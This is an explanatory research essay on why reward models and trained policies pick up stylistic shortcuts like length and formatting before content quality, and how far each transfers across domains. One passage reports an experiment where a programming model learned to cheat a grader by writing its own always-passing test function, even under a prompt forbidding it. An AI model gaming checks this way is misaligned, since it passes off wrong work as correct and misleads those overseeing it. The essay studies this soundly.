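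Another penalty in the same experiments applied only to text written after the first correct answer, which discouraged pointless checking. Combined with training on examples that left out the closing summary, it shortened common-sense answers by 45% compared with the original model, but programming answers by only 8%. The team attributes the small effect on programming to training the model only on mathematics. Another reason may be that a program has no single final value at which the model can stop.

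### Accuracy and shortcuts in the same run

Those experiments provide little evidence about whether accuracy spreads, because the run without a penalty barely improved accuracy even in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues ran another experiment in which a model could learn both a skill and a shortcut. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems, always with a prompt describing an expert Python programmer. The grader had a loophole: a model could get full reward for a wrong solution by defining its own test function that always passes. Like a stylistic shortcut, this form of cheating earns reward without a better answer, though it is not a style feature.

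| System prompt in the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert programmer (used in training) | 38.0% | 45.4% | 0% | 49.8% |
| None | 43.3% | 43.3% | 0% | 41.8% |
| Helpful assistant | 37.3% | 43.3% | 0% | 54.7% |
| Instruction not to cheat | 39.3% | 44.0% | 0% | 53.6% |

The shortcut spread completely, even to a prompt that forbade it. The skill seems to have spread to every prompt too. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points under the training prompt and by an average of 3.6 under the others, but the prompts started from different levels and ended within about two points of each other, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The test changed only the system prompt and not the kind of problem, so it measured only a narrow form of transfer for both the skill and the shortcut.

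Yin and colleagues tested a much larger change of setting by training a model on chat with a reward model. Its answers became longer only in chat, but its accuracy improved in mathematics and programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, its score rose from 58.5% to 82.3%, close to the 82.9% reached by a model trained on mathematics with an automatic checker. Some of the programming gain may come from learning to present code in the expected form. After one pass through the training prompts, the chat-trained model scored only 20.1%, and Yin and colleagues attribute such early scores mostly to the response format. In mathematics, they checked the errors directly and found that reasoning mistakes had fallen from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%.

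The gains were much smaller when training started from a Llama model that could already follow instructions. Chat training raised its length-adjusted win rate on general requests from 20.8% to 35.1%, but its mathematics score rose only from 43.6% to 47.2% and its programming score from 54.9% to 56.7%. Training on mathematics with a checker did no better, at 46.8% in mathematics and 56.7% in programming, so the small gains from chat training don't show that accuracy failed to transfer.

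## Why do models learn style before content?

Models probably learn style before content because style is easier to detect. Counting lines or asterisks takes far less computation than telling a sound proof from a flawed one. Neural networks tend to rely on easy features even when harder ones predict the labels better. Most of the controlled evidence comes from small networks trained on images or artificial data, but a large study of forum votes shows a similar pattern in language models.

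### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses artificial data to define precisely how simple a feature is. Each example had a positive or negative label and several features, each a single number. For the simplest feature, all the positive examples had values above zero and all the negative ones below, so one cut along the number line separated them. For the complex features, positive and negative examples alternated in five or seven bands, so separating them took four or six cuts.

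When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied entirely on the simple one. Shah and colleagues showed this by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but didn't change when they shuffled the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing from the data.

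The team then made the simple feature less reliable, so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. They scored 98% or more on the training examples, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning to use a complex feature.

Length is a much weaker cue than that. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer won only 56% to 63% of the time, so a reward model that used only length would get about two pairs in five wrong. The experiments show that a network can miss a better feature altogether, but a cue as weak as length is less likely to cause this.

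Networks also rely more on some features than others, even when all of them predict the label equally well. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They then tested the networks on new combinations in which each feature matched a different label. Three quite different kinds of network relied mainly on colour. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied mainly on size.

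Scimeca and colleagues suggest that far more settings of a network's weights produce a colour rule than a shape rule, so training is more likely to find a colour rule. Their second result may help explain why removing one stylistic shortcut can strengthen another. For example, when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, their model's answers became more confident in tone.

### Availability and predictivity

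A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two separately. They generated inputs of 100 numbers that contained two overlapping signals, and made one more available by making it larger. When the signals were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the difference in size was big enough, the networks preferred the larger signal even if it was less predictive. The effect was stronger in networks with more layers.

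Likewise, in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. In a set of bird photographs, the type of bird matched the label 99% of the time, yet the background influenced the network more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings.

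Hermann and colleagues also worked out the trade-off mathematically for a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common component that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the size of the signal and μ measures its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as large. The result gives only the direction of the bias, which could be very slight at that point. A network without the ReLU step has no such bias at all.

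Something like this may apply to text. Bold type and line breaks recur throughout an answer, while an error can be a single word, such as "entanglement" in place of "superposition" in a sentence about Schrödinger's cat. The style feature takes up more of the answer, much like the background of a photograph. This is only an analogy, because Hermann and colleagues didn't test language models.

Some preference data makes style an especially easy shortcut. Developers often have a stronger and a weaker model answer the same prompt, then treat the stronger model's answer as the winner. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) calls length a "trivial shortcut" in such pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families. It also examines mathematics answers from two Olmo 2 models that wrote at similar length, and finds that features such as bold type and heading marks accounted for most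 of the structural variation between their answers. A model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the stronger model's formatting without learning why its answers are better. The study didn't change these features during training, so it can't show that this happened.

### The first training step

A small calculation shows how a less predictive feature can get ahead. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up two weighted features:

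r = (length weight × length) + (quality weight × quality)

Both weights start at zero. For each pair, let d be the preferred answer's value on a feature minus the rejected answer's, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the actual winner. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a training step changes each weight by

step size × average of (1 − p) × d

When both weights are zero, the model gives every answer the same score, so p is 0.5 for every pair. The first step therefore moves each weight by half the step size times the average difference. Moya and colleagues derive the same rule for DPO, with an extra factor of β.

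Suppose the answers in a pair always differ by 3 units of length and 1 unit of quality. The longer answer wins 65% of the time, so the winner is longer by an average of 0.65 × 3 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.9 units. The better answer wins 80% of the time, so the winner is better by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units. The table uses a step size of 0.1. Its last two rows assume that length and quality agree with the label independently of each other.

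| | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | 65% | 80% |
| Average difference | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weight after one step | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| Effect on the score gap after one step | 0.135 | 0.03 |
| Weight at the end of training | 0.21 | 1.39 |
| Effect on the score gap at the end | 0.62 | 1.39 |

After one training step, length changes the gap between two scores by 0.135, while quality changes it by only 0.03, so the model scores the longer answer higher even when the shorter one is better. It therefore ranks every pair by length and is right 65% of the time, whereas ranking by quality alone would be right 80% of the time.

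The model learns length first because length has a larger scale. If answers differed by only 1 unit of length, the average difference would be 0.3 and the model would rely more on quality from the start. In a real network, scale corresponds to how strongly the internal representation changes with a feature, which is part of what Hermann and colleagues mean by availability.

In this example, quality overtakes length after a little under 30 steps, partly because the factor (1 − p) gives more influence to pairs that the model gets wrong. As the model learns to favor longer answers, training increasingly concentrates on the pairs that length can't explain. If length alone had reached its final effect of 0.62, the model would give the winner a probability of 65% when the longer answer won and 35% when the shorter one did. A pair won by the shorter answer would then affect the weights almost twice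 as much as one won by the longer answer.

The model ends up ranking every pair by quality. Length keeps a positive weight because it still carries some information about the label, and the model becomes overconfident in long answers if that connection later disappears. But learning length first doesn't by itself make a model permanently put length before quality. A result from Hermann and colleagues is more relevant to that permanent preference. They found a lasting bias towards available features in networks with nonlinear units, which include reward models.

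### How much data makes content worth learning

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate when a network will switch from a simple feature to a complex one. Imagine sending the labels of a preference dataset to someone who already has the prompts and answers. One way is to send a rule that predicts the labels, followed by enough extra information to correct its mistakes. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe but leaves fewer mistakes. The account treats a trained network as if it had found the cheapest combination:

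total cost = cost of describing the rule + N × excess cost per example

N is the number of examples. The excess cost is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule needs compared with the best possible predictor.

For illustration, suppose that "prefer the longer answer" takes 20 bits to describe and has an excess cost of 0.30 bits per pair. A rule that judges quality takes 20,000 bits but has an excess cost of only 0.05. With 10,000 pairs, the length rule costs 3,020 bits in total and the quality rule 20,500, so length is much the better bargain. With a million pairs, the length rule costs about 300,000 bits and the quality rule 70,000. The costs are equal when

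20 + 0.30N = 20,000 + 0.05N

which gives an N of about 80,000. If the quality rule saved only half as much per pair, the switch would need about 160,000 pairs.

On this account, relying on a shortcut is a reasonable response to a small dataset, and more data should help. But Marty and colleagues point out that too much data can do harm. Past a certain point, a network can learn a rule that is even more complicated than judging quality, and that predicts the training labels better by exploiting peculiarities of the training data. Suppose a preference dataset combines votes from several websites. A reward model with enough data might learn to recognise each site by its users' writing and predict what its voters like. It would do very well on those sites, but what it learned about them wouldn't help on a new one. The best amount of data for learning quality would then lie between two limits.

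Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by having networks tell whether a handwritten digit in a picture was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In tests of the second prediction, the pictures also had small watermarks that helped identify which part of the data each picture came from. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns.

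The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the shape of the digit when they had more. In the tests with watermarks, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. The switches were gradual, whereas the formula predicts sudden ones. Across the variations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

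Part of this agreement comes from how the team measured simplicity. They used the number of examples a network needed to learn a rule to estimate how many bits it takes to describe that rule. A "simple" rule is therefore by definition one that networks learn from few examples, which makes "networks learn simple rules first" nearly circular. The formula still makes a real prediction, because the team measured each feature on its own and then predicted what a network would do when all of them were present. But the networks started from random weights and learned to classify coloured digits. The experiments used no language or preference data, and nobody has measured how many bits it would take to describe a rule for judging answers.

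### Learning curves from 15 million comparisons

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test on preference data. It trained reward models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one, and the models saw each pair only once.

To study the role of length, Wang and colleagues divided a separate set of Stack Exchange pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won and 57% on pairs where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly stable, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, by about the same number of points each time the amount of data doubled.

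A model that judged only by length would have scored 100% on pairs won by the longer answer and 0% on the others. At the earliest measurement, the models chose the longer answer in only 43% of the pairs where it was wrong, so they were already using something besides length. Because each training step used 10,000 pairs, the measurements may have missed a brief stage of relying on length alone. The curves show that the models quickly got most of the benefit of length and took much longer to learn the exceptions.

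The gap between 82% and 57% could also arise because pairs in which the shorter answer wins are harder to predict. Longer answers often reflect more effort, so when a shorter one wins, the reason may be subtle or the votes may be unreliable. Even a model that ignored length might do worse on those pairs.

Wang and colleagues also found that length correlated more strongly with the models' predictions than with the votes, which they interpret as over-reliance on length. Some of that difference is expected, since a mild tendency in the labels can become a consistent one in a model's choices, as it can with lists. The better evidence is that the correlation between length and predictions fell as training continued and was lower in larger models. When the team used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers to a prompt, the chosen answers also became shorter during training.

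More data improved judgement of correctness mainly in the larger models. On tests with known right answers in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest model improved on none. A small model may therefore continue to rely on style however many comparisons it is trained on, because it can't judge content.

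The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a better way to represent preferences. That would fit a switch from one rule to another, but the drop happened only once, and they don't show what changed inside the model.

### Simple for which model?

A reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text, and this pretraining changes which features it can easily use. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In one task, each prompt began with a film rating, and the model earned reward for continuing with positive text if the rating was above 6 and negative text otherwise. In training, the word "review" appeared alongside the high ratings,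 so the model could follow either the rating or the word.

They ran several such tasks and measured how easily a classifier could learn to detect each feature from GPT-2's internal representations. When a misleading feature was easier to detect than the intended one, the trained model tended to follow it. Adding examples in which the misleading feature appeared alone corrected this, but these examples had to make up 1% of the training data in a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces.

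A short program can count spaces, but the number of spaces was the hardest of these features for GPT-2 to use. The length of the program needed to compute a feature is therefore a poor guide to how easily a language model can use that feature. Cruz and colleagues tested a small model with only one misleading feature at a time, but their result suggests that pretraining could make content, as well as style, easier to use.

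Earlier work on pretraining is consistent with this. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained RoBERTa language models on different amounts of text, then trained them to classify sentences using examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. Pretraining could lead the models to favor the grammatical rule, but only with a great deal of text. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) uses a simplified mathematical example to argue that learning to predict hidden words makes a model less likely to depend on a single misleading word later.

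In the compression account, pretraining shortens the description of the complex rule, because the network already contains much of what the rule requires. If pretraining cut the description of the quality rule from 20,000 bits to 2,000, the switch in the example above would come at about 8,000 pairs instead of 80,000. One model could then learn about quality from the same dataset that leads another to learn mostly about length.

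In a WorldPM comparison of this kind, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 comparisons, starting from either an ordinary Qwen2.5 model or one already trained on the 15 million forum pairs. The table shows their accuracy on OffsetBias, a test in which the wrong answers are well written but contain errors or miss the point. The corrected scores adjust for length and formatting, so a large difference between the original and corrected scores means that style caused many of the mistakes.

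| Starting model | Accuracy | Accuracy after style correction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, ordinary | 63.8% | 78.9% | 15 |
| 7 billion parameters, forum-trained | 82.4% | 86.6% | 4 |
| 72 billion parameters, ordinary | 76.3% | 83.1% | 7 |
| 72 billion parameters, forum-trained | 85.8% | 89.8% | 4 |

Style hurt the forum-trained models much less than the two ordinary ones, and it hurt the larger ordinary model less than the smaller one, although all four used the same 7,000 comparisons. This fits the idea that a model relies less on style when it can already judge content well. But the forum-trained models had also been trained on many pairs in which the shorter answer won, so they may just have started with a weaker preference for length.

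### What simplicity leaves unexplained

Length is a simple feature, so a model will probably learn it early, but simplicity doesn't determine whether the model will reward or penalise it, since "prefer the shorter answer" is as simple a rule as "prefer the longer answer". Fein and colleagues found that some recent reward models do penalise padding. The direction of the preference comes from the training data and from developers' attempts to correct earlier models.

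The strength of reward models' preferences for style features isn't closely related to how simple those features are, either. Length is about as simple as a style feature can be, yet the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured it much less than list structure. These models differed from people most over vagueness and jargon, which no simple count can measure.

A habit that is easy to learn also may not transfer widely. The compression account gives one reason to expect wide transfer, because "prefer lists" is a shorter rule than "prefer lists in answers to how-to questions". If the training data contains only how-to questions, the extra condition lengthens the rule and saves no bits in encoding the preferences. But a pretrained model can easily tell a how-to question from a mathematics problem, so the condition may take few bits to describe. If it took 20 bits and saved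 0.05 bits on each mathematics pair, 400 such pairs would offset the added length. A modest amount of mathematics in the preference data could then be enough to keep the habit out of mathematics answers.

The rule "prefer correct answers" is as unconditional as "prefer lists", so the compression account gives no reason for it to spread less widely. If it does spread less, this is probably because a model that can recognise correct answers to history questions may be unable to recognise correct proofs.

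Length can carry over to other languages and subjects because every answer has a length, and a model can judge it without using the prompt. Some other very simple features, such as the word "delve", don't carry over to other languages.

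## Why does a style preference survive a change of subject?

A style preference can survive a change of subject because a model can apply it without knowing anything about the subject. For example, a model that prefers longer answers can compare the lengths of two answers about tax law, but it needs the question and some knowledge of tax law to tell whether either is right. If it lacks that knowledge, it has little to weigh against its preference, so length can determine more of its choices even if the preference is no stronger than before.

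### A constant bonus for style

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of two parts:

score = style term + quality term

Suppose a model scores two answers to the same prompt, a long one and a shorter one that is better. The long answer scores 1.0 higher for style in every subject. The short answer scores 2.0 higher for quality in chat, where the model judges well, but only 0.4 higher in an unfamiliar field, where the model can barely tell the two apart. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference in total scores into the probability that the model prefers one answer to the other.

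| | Chat | Unfamiliar field |
|---|---|---|
| Quality advantage of the better answer | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Style advantage of the longer answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Better answer's lead in total score | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Probability of preferring the better answer | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| The same, with no style term | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| The same, if the better answer were also the longer one | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In chat, the bonus for length only makes the model less confident in the right choice, but in the unfamiliar field the same bonus reverses the choice because the model is worse at judging quality there. Someone who measured only how often the longer answer won would wrongly conclude that the model was more biased in the new field.

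Removing the style term in the unfamiliar field would raise the probability only to 0.60, because the model would still have little information about the field. This may be why correcting for style improved Wang, Donoway and Murfet's Gemma model by 36 points on hard chat comparisons but by almost nothing on code.

In practice, the amount that style adds to a score isn't constant. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a second network that learns to predict a reward model's scores from length alone, using a curve rather than a straight line. An extra paragraph might therefore add a lot to a short answer's score and nothing to a long one's. A length preference also has less effect in a subject where all the answers are about the same length.

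### How much of the score depends on the prompt?

Researchers can test how much a reward model uses the prompt by replacing it with a different one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs of answers from two datasets that a Llama-based reward model had trained on. It compared the gap between the two answers' scores under the original prompt with the gaps under prompts chosen at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred near their original values, so the model would often have favoured the same answer whatever the question was.

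In ordinary training, a given pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt. The model can therefore lower the loss by widening the gap between the two scores, whether or not it uses the prompt.

The part of a score that doesn't depend on the prompt includes more than style, however. Judging whether an answer is relevant and sufficient requires the prompt, but a reader who knows the field can spot some errors without it, such as "17 × 3 = 41". The reward model had also trained on these pairs, so it may have memorized which answers won. The result with swapped prompts is therefore an upper bound on how much style could explain.

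Mao and colleagues separate the two parts by looking for the number that, when subtracted from the gap, leaves the model with no preference on average across prompts. Suppose the gap between two answers is 3 with one prompt and 1 with another, and both prompts are equally likely. The prompt-free gap is then 2, and the parts that depend on the prompt are +1 and −1. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum may not describe every reward model well.

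They then built a dataset in which the longer answer won 80% of the time and trained a small Llama model on it. The prompt-free gap grew in favour of longer answers much faster than the part that depended on the prompt. When they trained first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. It rose by about 9 points in both chat and safety, but by only 2 in reasoning, which covers mathematics and code.

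In another experiment, the researchers added reversed copies of some comparisons. Each copy's prompt also asked for the shortest or longest possible response, whichever made the originally losing answer win. A model could learn from both versions by reading the prompts, but ordinary training produced a strong preference for the answers that had originally lost, regardless of the prompt. Accuracy in reasoning fell to 36.5%, compared with 49.0% for a model trained without the copies. The copies added information only about requests for long and short answers, yet training on them made the model worse at judging mathematics and code.

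### Why the data doesn't separate style from substance

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with a causal diagram. In it, how much better one answer meets the request depends on the prompt and both answers, while what the paper calls artefacts, such as length, bold type and stock phrases, depend only on the answers. The training data doesn't always show whether the preference label depends on the artefacts or only on how well each answer meets the request.

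If the winning answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens. Both answers in an ordinary pair also address the prompt, so the model gets no examples of a well-formatted answer losing because it answers a different question.

Liu and colleagues added examples of this kind by borrowing answers from other prompts. They labeled an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as a tie. A winning answer with bold type keeps that formatting when it is borrowed, but it now loses or ties, so the bold type no longer helps predict the label. They dropped many of the new examples that the original reward model already handled well, and the training set grew from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million examples.

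| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | With borrowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Harder chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |

A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters and had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 2,416 characters and 33.5% for one trained with the ordinary model. Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning answers. The method made the reward model more robust to this shortcut, even though they hadn't specified the phrase in advance.

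The lower accuracy in reasoning is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts affect mathematics and code less, but RM-Bench found a large effect of style in mathematics. The ties may be part of the reason, because the method labels a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem as equally good when they appear under a different prompt. This trains the model to ignore errors it could detect without the prompt. In the diagram, an arithmetic error is an artefact, just as bold type is, because it depends only on the answer.

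In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and measured how much an answer reveals about its prompt. They trained a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. Each of the 20,000 training prompts had four answers from different sources, so that differences in style would tend to cancel out. A smaller reconstruction error means that the answer matches its prompt more closely.

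Lu and colleagues tested this measure on 300 preference pairs from general help, mathematics and safety. It scored the preferred answer above a restyled version of the same answer 87.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. An answer can match its prompt closely and still be wrong, since a flawed proof is about the same theorem as a sound one. Refusals can also look off topic, so the researchers did not use the measure for pairs where it conflicted too strongly with the label.

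Adding the measure to ordinary preference labels still raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. Prompt-independence therefore explains part of why style transfers so easily. But taking the prompt into account doesn't give a model the knowledge of the field that it also needs.

### A general rule and its exceptions

A reward model can also fit its training data by learning a general rule and memorising the exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this in two sets of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. For each dataset, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 random subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They then calculated

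memorisation = P(correct when trained on the pair) − P(correct when not trained on it)

where P is the average probability that the models gave to the answer the person had preferred. If the models give the winner a probability of 0.95 after training on a pair and 0.90 without it, memorisation is only 0.05, because a general rule already covers the pair. If the figures are 0.95 and 0.30, memorisation is 0.65. The models could learn that label, but what they learned from other pairs pointed the wrong way.

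Verhoeven and colleagues used AI models to describe each answer by 84 features, including its length, complexity, emotion and politeness, then checked which features were associated with memorisation. Preference models tended to predict the preferred answer correctly without having seen the pair when that answer was longer or more complex, but tended to need training on the pair when it was shorter or simpler. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had very brief preferred answers, some of them a single word.

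The models also learned to favour answers that complied with a request and had to memorise cases in which a refusal was preferred. Most of the features influenced predictions more on unseen pairs than on training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models apply rules such as "longer is better" too widely, memorise the exceptions, and rely on the rules for new examples.

If models learn a general rule about length and memorize the exceptions, that would explain why a shortcut can look mild in training and become stronger elsewhere. Remembering that "Yes" beat a paragraph in one conversation doesn't help a model judge answers to a new question, but it can still apply the rule about length.

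But the experiment didn't include a new subject. The unseen pairs came from different users in the same two datasets. The analysis is also correlational, and one-word answers may be hard to predict for reasons other than their length. It was harder to tell what distinguished the memorised pairs in COMMUNITY, where a single model wrote all the answers to each prompt. The features explained 52% of the variation in performance on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in COMMUNITY, so other causes may also matter. A larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

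### The words that training changes

Unlike a reward model, which only has to recognise a long answer, a policy has to write one. The policy uses the same weights to write about cooking and chemistry, so training it to begin a recipe with "Here are some" also changes weights that help choose the first words of a chemistry answer.

The amount of spillover varies. For reward models, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows that a training step changes an unseen answer's reward a lot when that reward and the loss on the training pair depend on the same weights in similar ways, and may barely change it when they don't. Sharing a network therefore makes spillover possible but not uniform, which fits the fact that the goblin habit barely spread beyond some prompts.

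Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at which words such training changes. They had a chat model answer 1,000 requests. For each token in the answers, they gave the original pretrained model the request and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

For one Llama 2 model and its chat version, the pretrained model's most likely token matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the pretrained model's three most likely 92.2% of the time. In one answer about a dog breed, the pretrained model would also have produced the name "Chihuahua" and the details of its size. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the pretrained model's top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Here" and "To", which can appear in an answer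 on any subject. Others belonged to greetings, refusals and the opening of numbered lists. The models in each pair differed most at the start of an answer.

If training mostly changes words that every subject uses, that could explain how a new style spreads across subjects. But two of the three chat models had learned only from demonstrations, so most of the comparison doesn't test preference training. The test also gave the pretrained model the chat model's earlier words, which could have guided it to the right content. Without them, it might have taken a different approach.

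In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) later tested how much of the change is superficial. They trained only the final layer of pretrained Llama 2 models to imitate the chat versions. This layer converts the network's internal representation into probabilities for the next token.

| Test and model size | Pretrained | New final layer only | Full chat model |
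|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7 billion | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13 billion | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful answers, 7 billion | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful answers, 13 billion | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new final layer was also enough to stop the models from complying with a set of harmful requests. It reproduced the chat model's behaviour almost perfectly in the first ten or so tokens of an answer and less well later.

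In one problem, the task was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The pretrained model added the prices per dozen without multiplying them by the number of dozens bought. With the new final layer, the model began with "To find the total cost" and correctly multiplied each price by the quantity, but it added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The full chat model got the sum right. The change in style had led the model to a better method but hadn't made its arithmetic reliable.

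The number of words that change is also a poor measure of how much the training taught. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) studied models that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. One training method left next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and another did so at more than 98%. As the pretrained model wrote solutions, the team replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. The pretrained model gradually recovered the trained model's gains as they replaced more tokens. Putting a similarly small number of the pretrained model's choices into the trained model's solutions eliminated the gains.

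Many of the tokens that mattered were ordinary words, and the same word could matter in one place but not another. Training changed the probability of "the" at some points in a solution but hardly at all in most places where it appeared. So Lin and colleagues' finding that chat training mostly changes words like "To" and "However" doesn't by itself show that the change was only stylistic.

The same difficulty affects the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns its knowledge in pretraining and later learns only which format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises terms such as "knowledge" and "format" as too vague, and proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. Post-training can make that program much shorter. By this measure, post-training makes existing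 abilities easier to use, and these can include finding the right answer as well as presenting it in a certain way.

### Is style a single direction inside the model?

A direction is one particular way of changing all the numbers in a model's internal representation together. Suppose that making any answer longer moves its representation along the same direction, d. If w is the list of weights in an ordinary reward model's scoring layer, the extra length changes the score by

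w · d

This is the same for a recipe and a proof, which would produce the constant style bonus in the worked example.

Fein and colleagues found that a single direction captures much of the length bias in reward models. They computed it by subtracting the average representation of concise, correct mathematics answers from the average representation of padded versions. Removing this direction from every answer's representation before scoring narrowed the gap between accuracy on concise and padded answers, both in reward models that had favoured padding and in those that had penalised it. The correction also worked on data unlike the examples used to find the direction, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2.

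A similar correction reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty, but it was not effective against sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues therefore distinguish simple biases, which mostly follow one direction, from complex ones, which depend more on context. A style preference may be either kind.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections learned on one dataset work on others. They found directions for features such as length, confidence and sycophancy in a single set of preferences, then changed only a reward model's final scoring weights so that it relied less on them. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, averaged over five reward models, rose from 52.5% to 58.7% with one correction and 60.8% with several. By comparison, further training with a method based on borrowed answers, as in *RRM*,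 reached 56.8%.

A correction can carry over like this only if the reward model represents the feature in a similar way in both datasets. But the features that matter most vary by dataset, so *BiasReducer* ranks the corrections again for each new dataset, using only the answers and their original scores. Length, for example, may influence the scores more in one dataset than in another, even if its direction is the same in both. Even with several corrections, the models still chose wrongly in about 39% of the hard comparisons, either because of remaining biases or because they couldn't identify the better answer.

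Policies may have a similar direction for wordiness. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used 50 pairs of long and short reasoning to calculate a direction from long to short. Adding this direction to the model's internal representations as the model reasoned shortened the reasoning by up to 67% on two sets of mathematics problems, with no loss of accuracy. The long reasoning contained more English and the short reasoning more mathematical notation, so the direction may represent a choice between words and symbols as much as length. Both tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the direction would shorten a history answer.

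A direction that works on average can also fail in individual cases. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built directions using seven kinds of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but they often pushed individual answers the opposite way. Directions meant to produce the same behaviour often differed with the kind of prompt. The method worked best when the examples used to calculate a direction all differed in roughly the same way. Researchers could test whether length has a consistent direction by calculating one from recipes, another from proofs and a third from programs, and measuring how similar the three are.

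## Does content quality really transfer less well?

Content quality doesn't always transfer less well than style. In several experiments, much of what a model learned about good answers carried over to new domains. Researchers apparently haven't yet measured both kinds of transfer in a way that allows a direct comparison. The gap is clearest when a model doesn't know enough about the new domain to recognise or write a good answer.

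### What a fair test would need

A fair test would train one model on data in which style and quality both predict the preferred answer, then measure both effects in the same new domain. It would express each effect as a share of its size in the old domain:

share carried over = change in the new domain / change in the old domain

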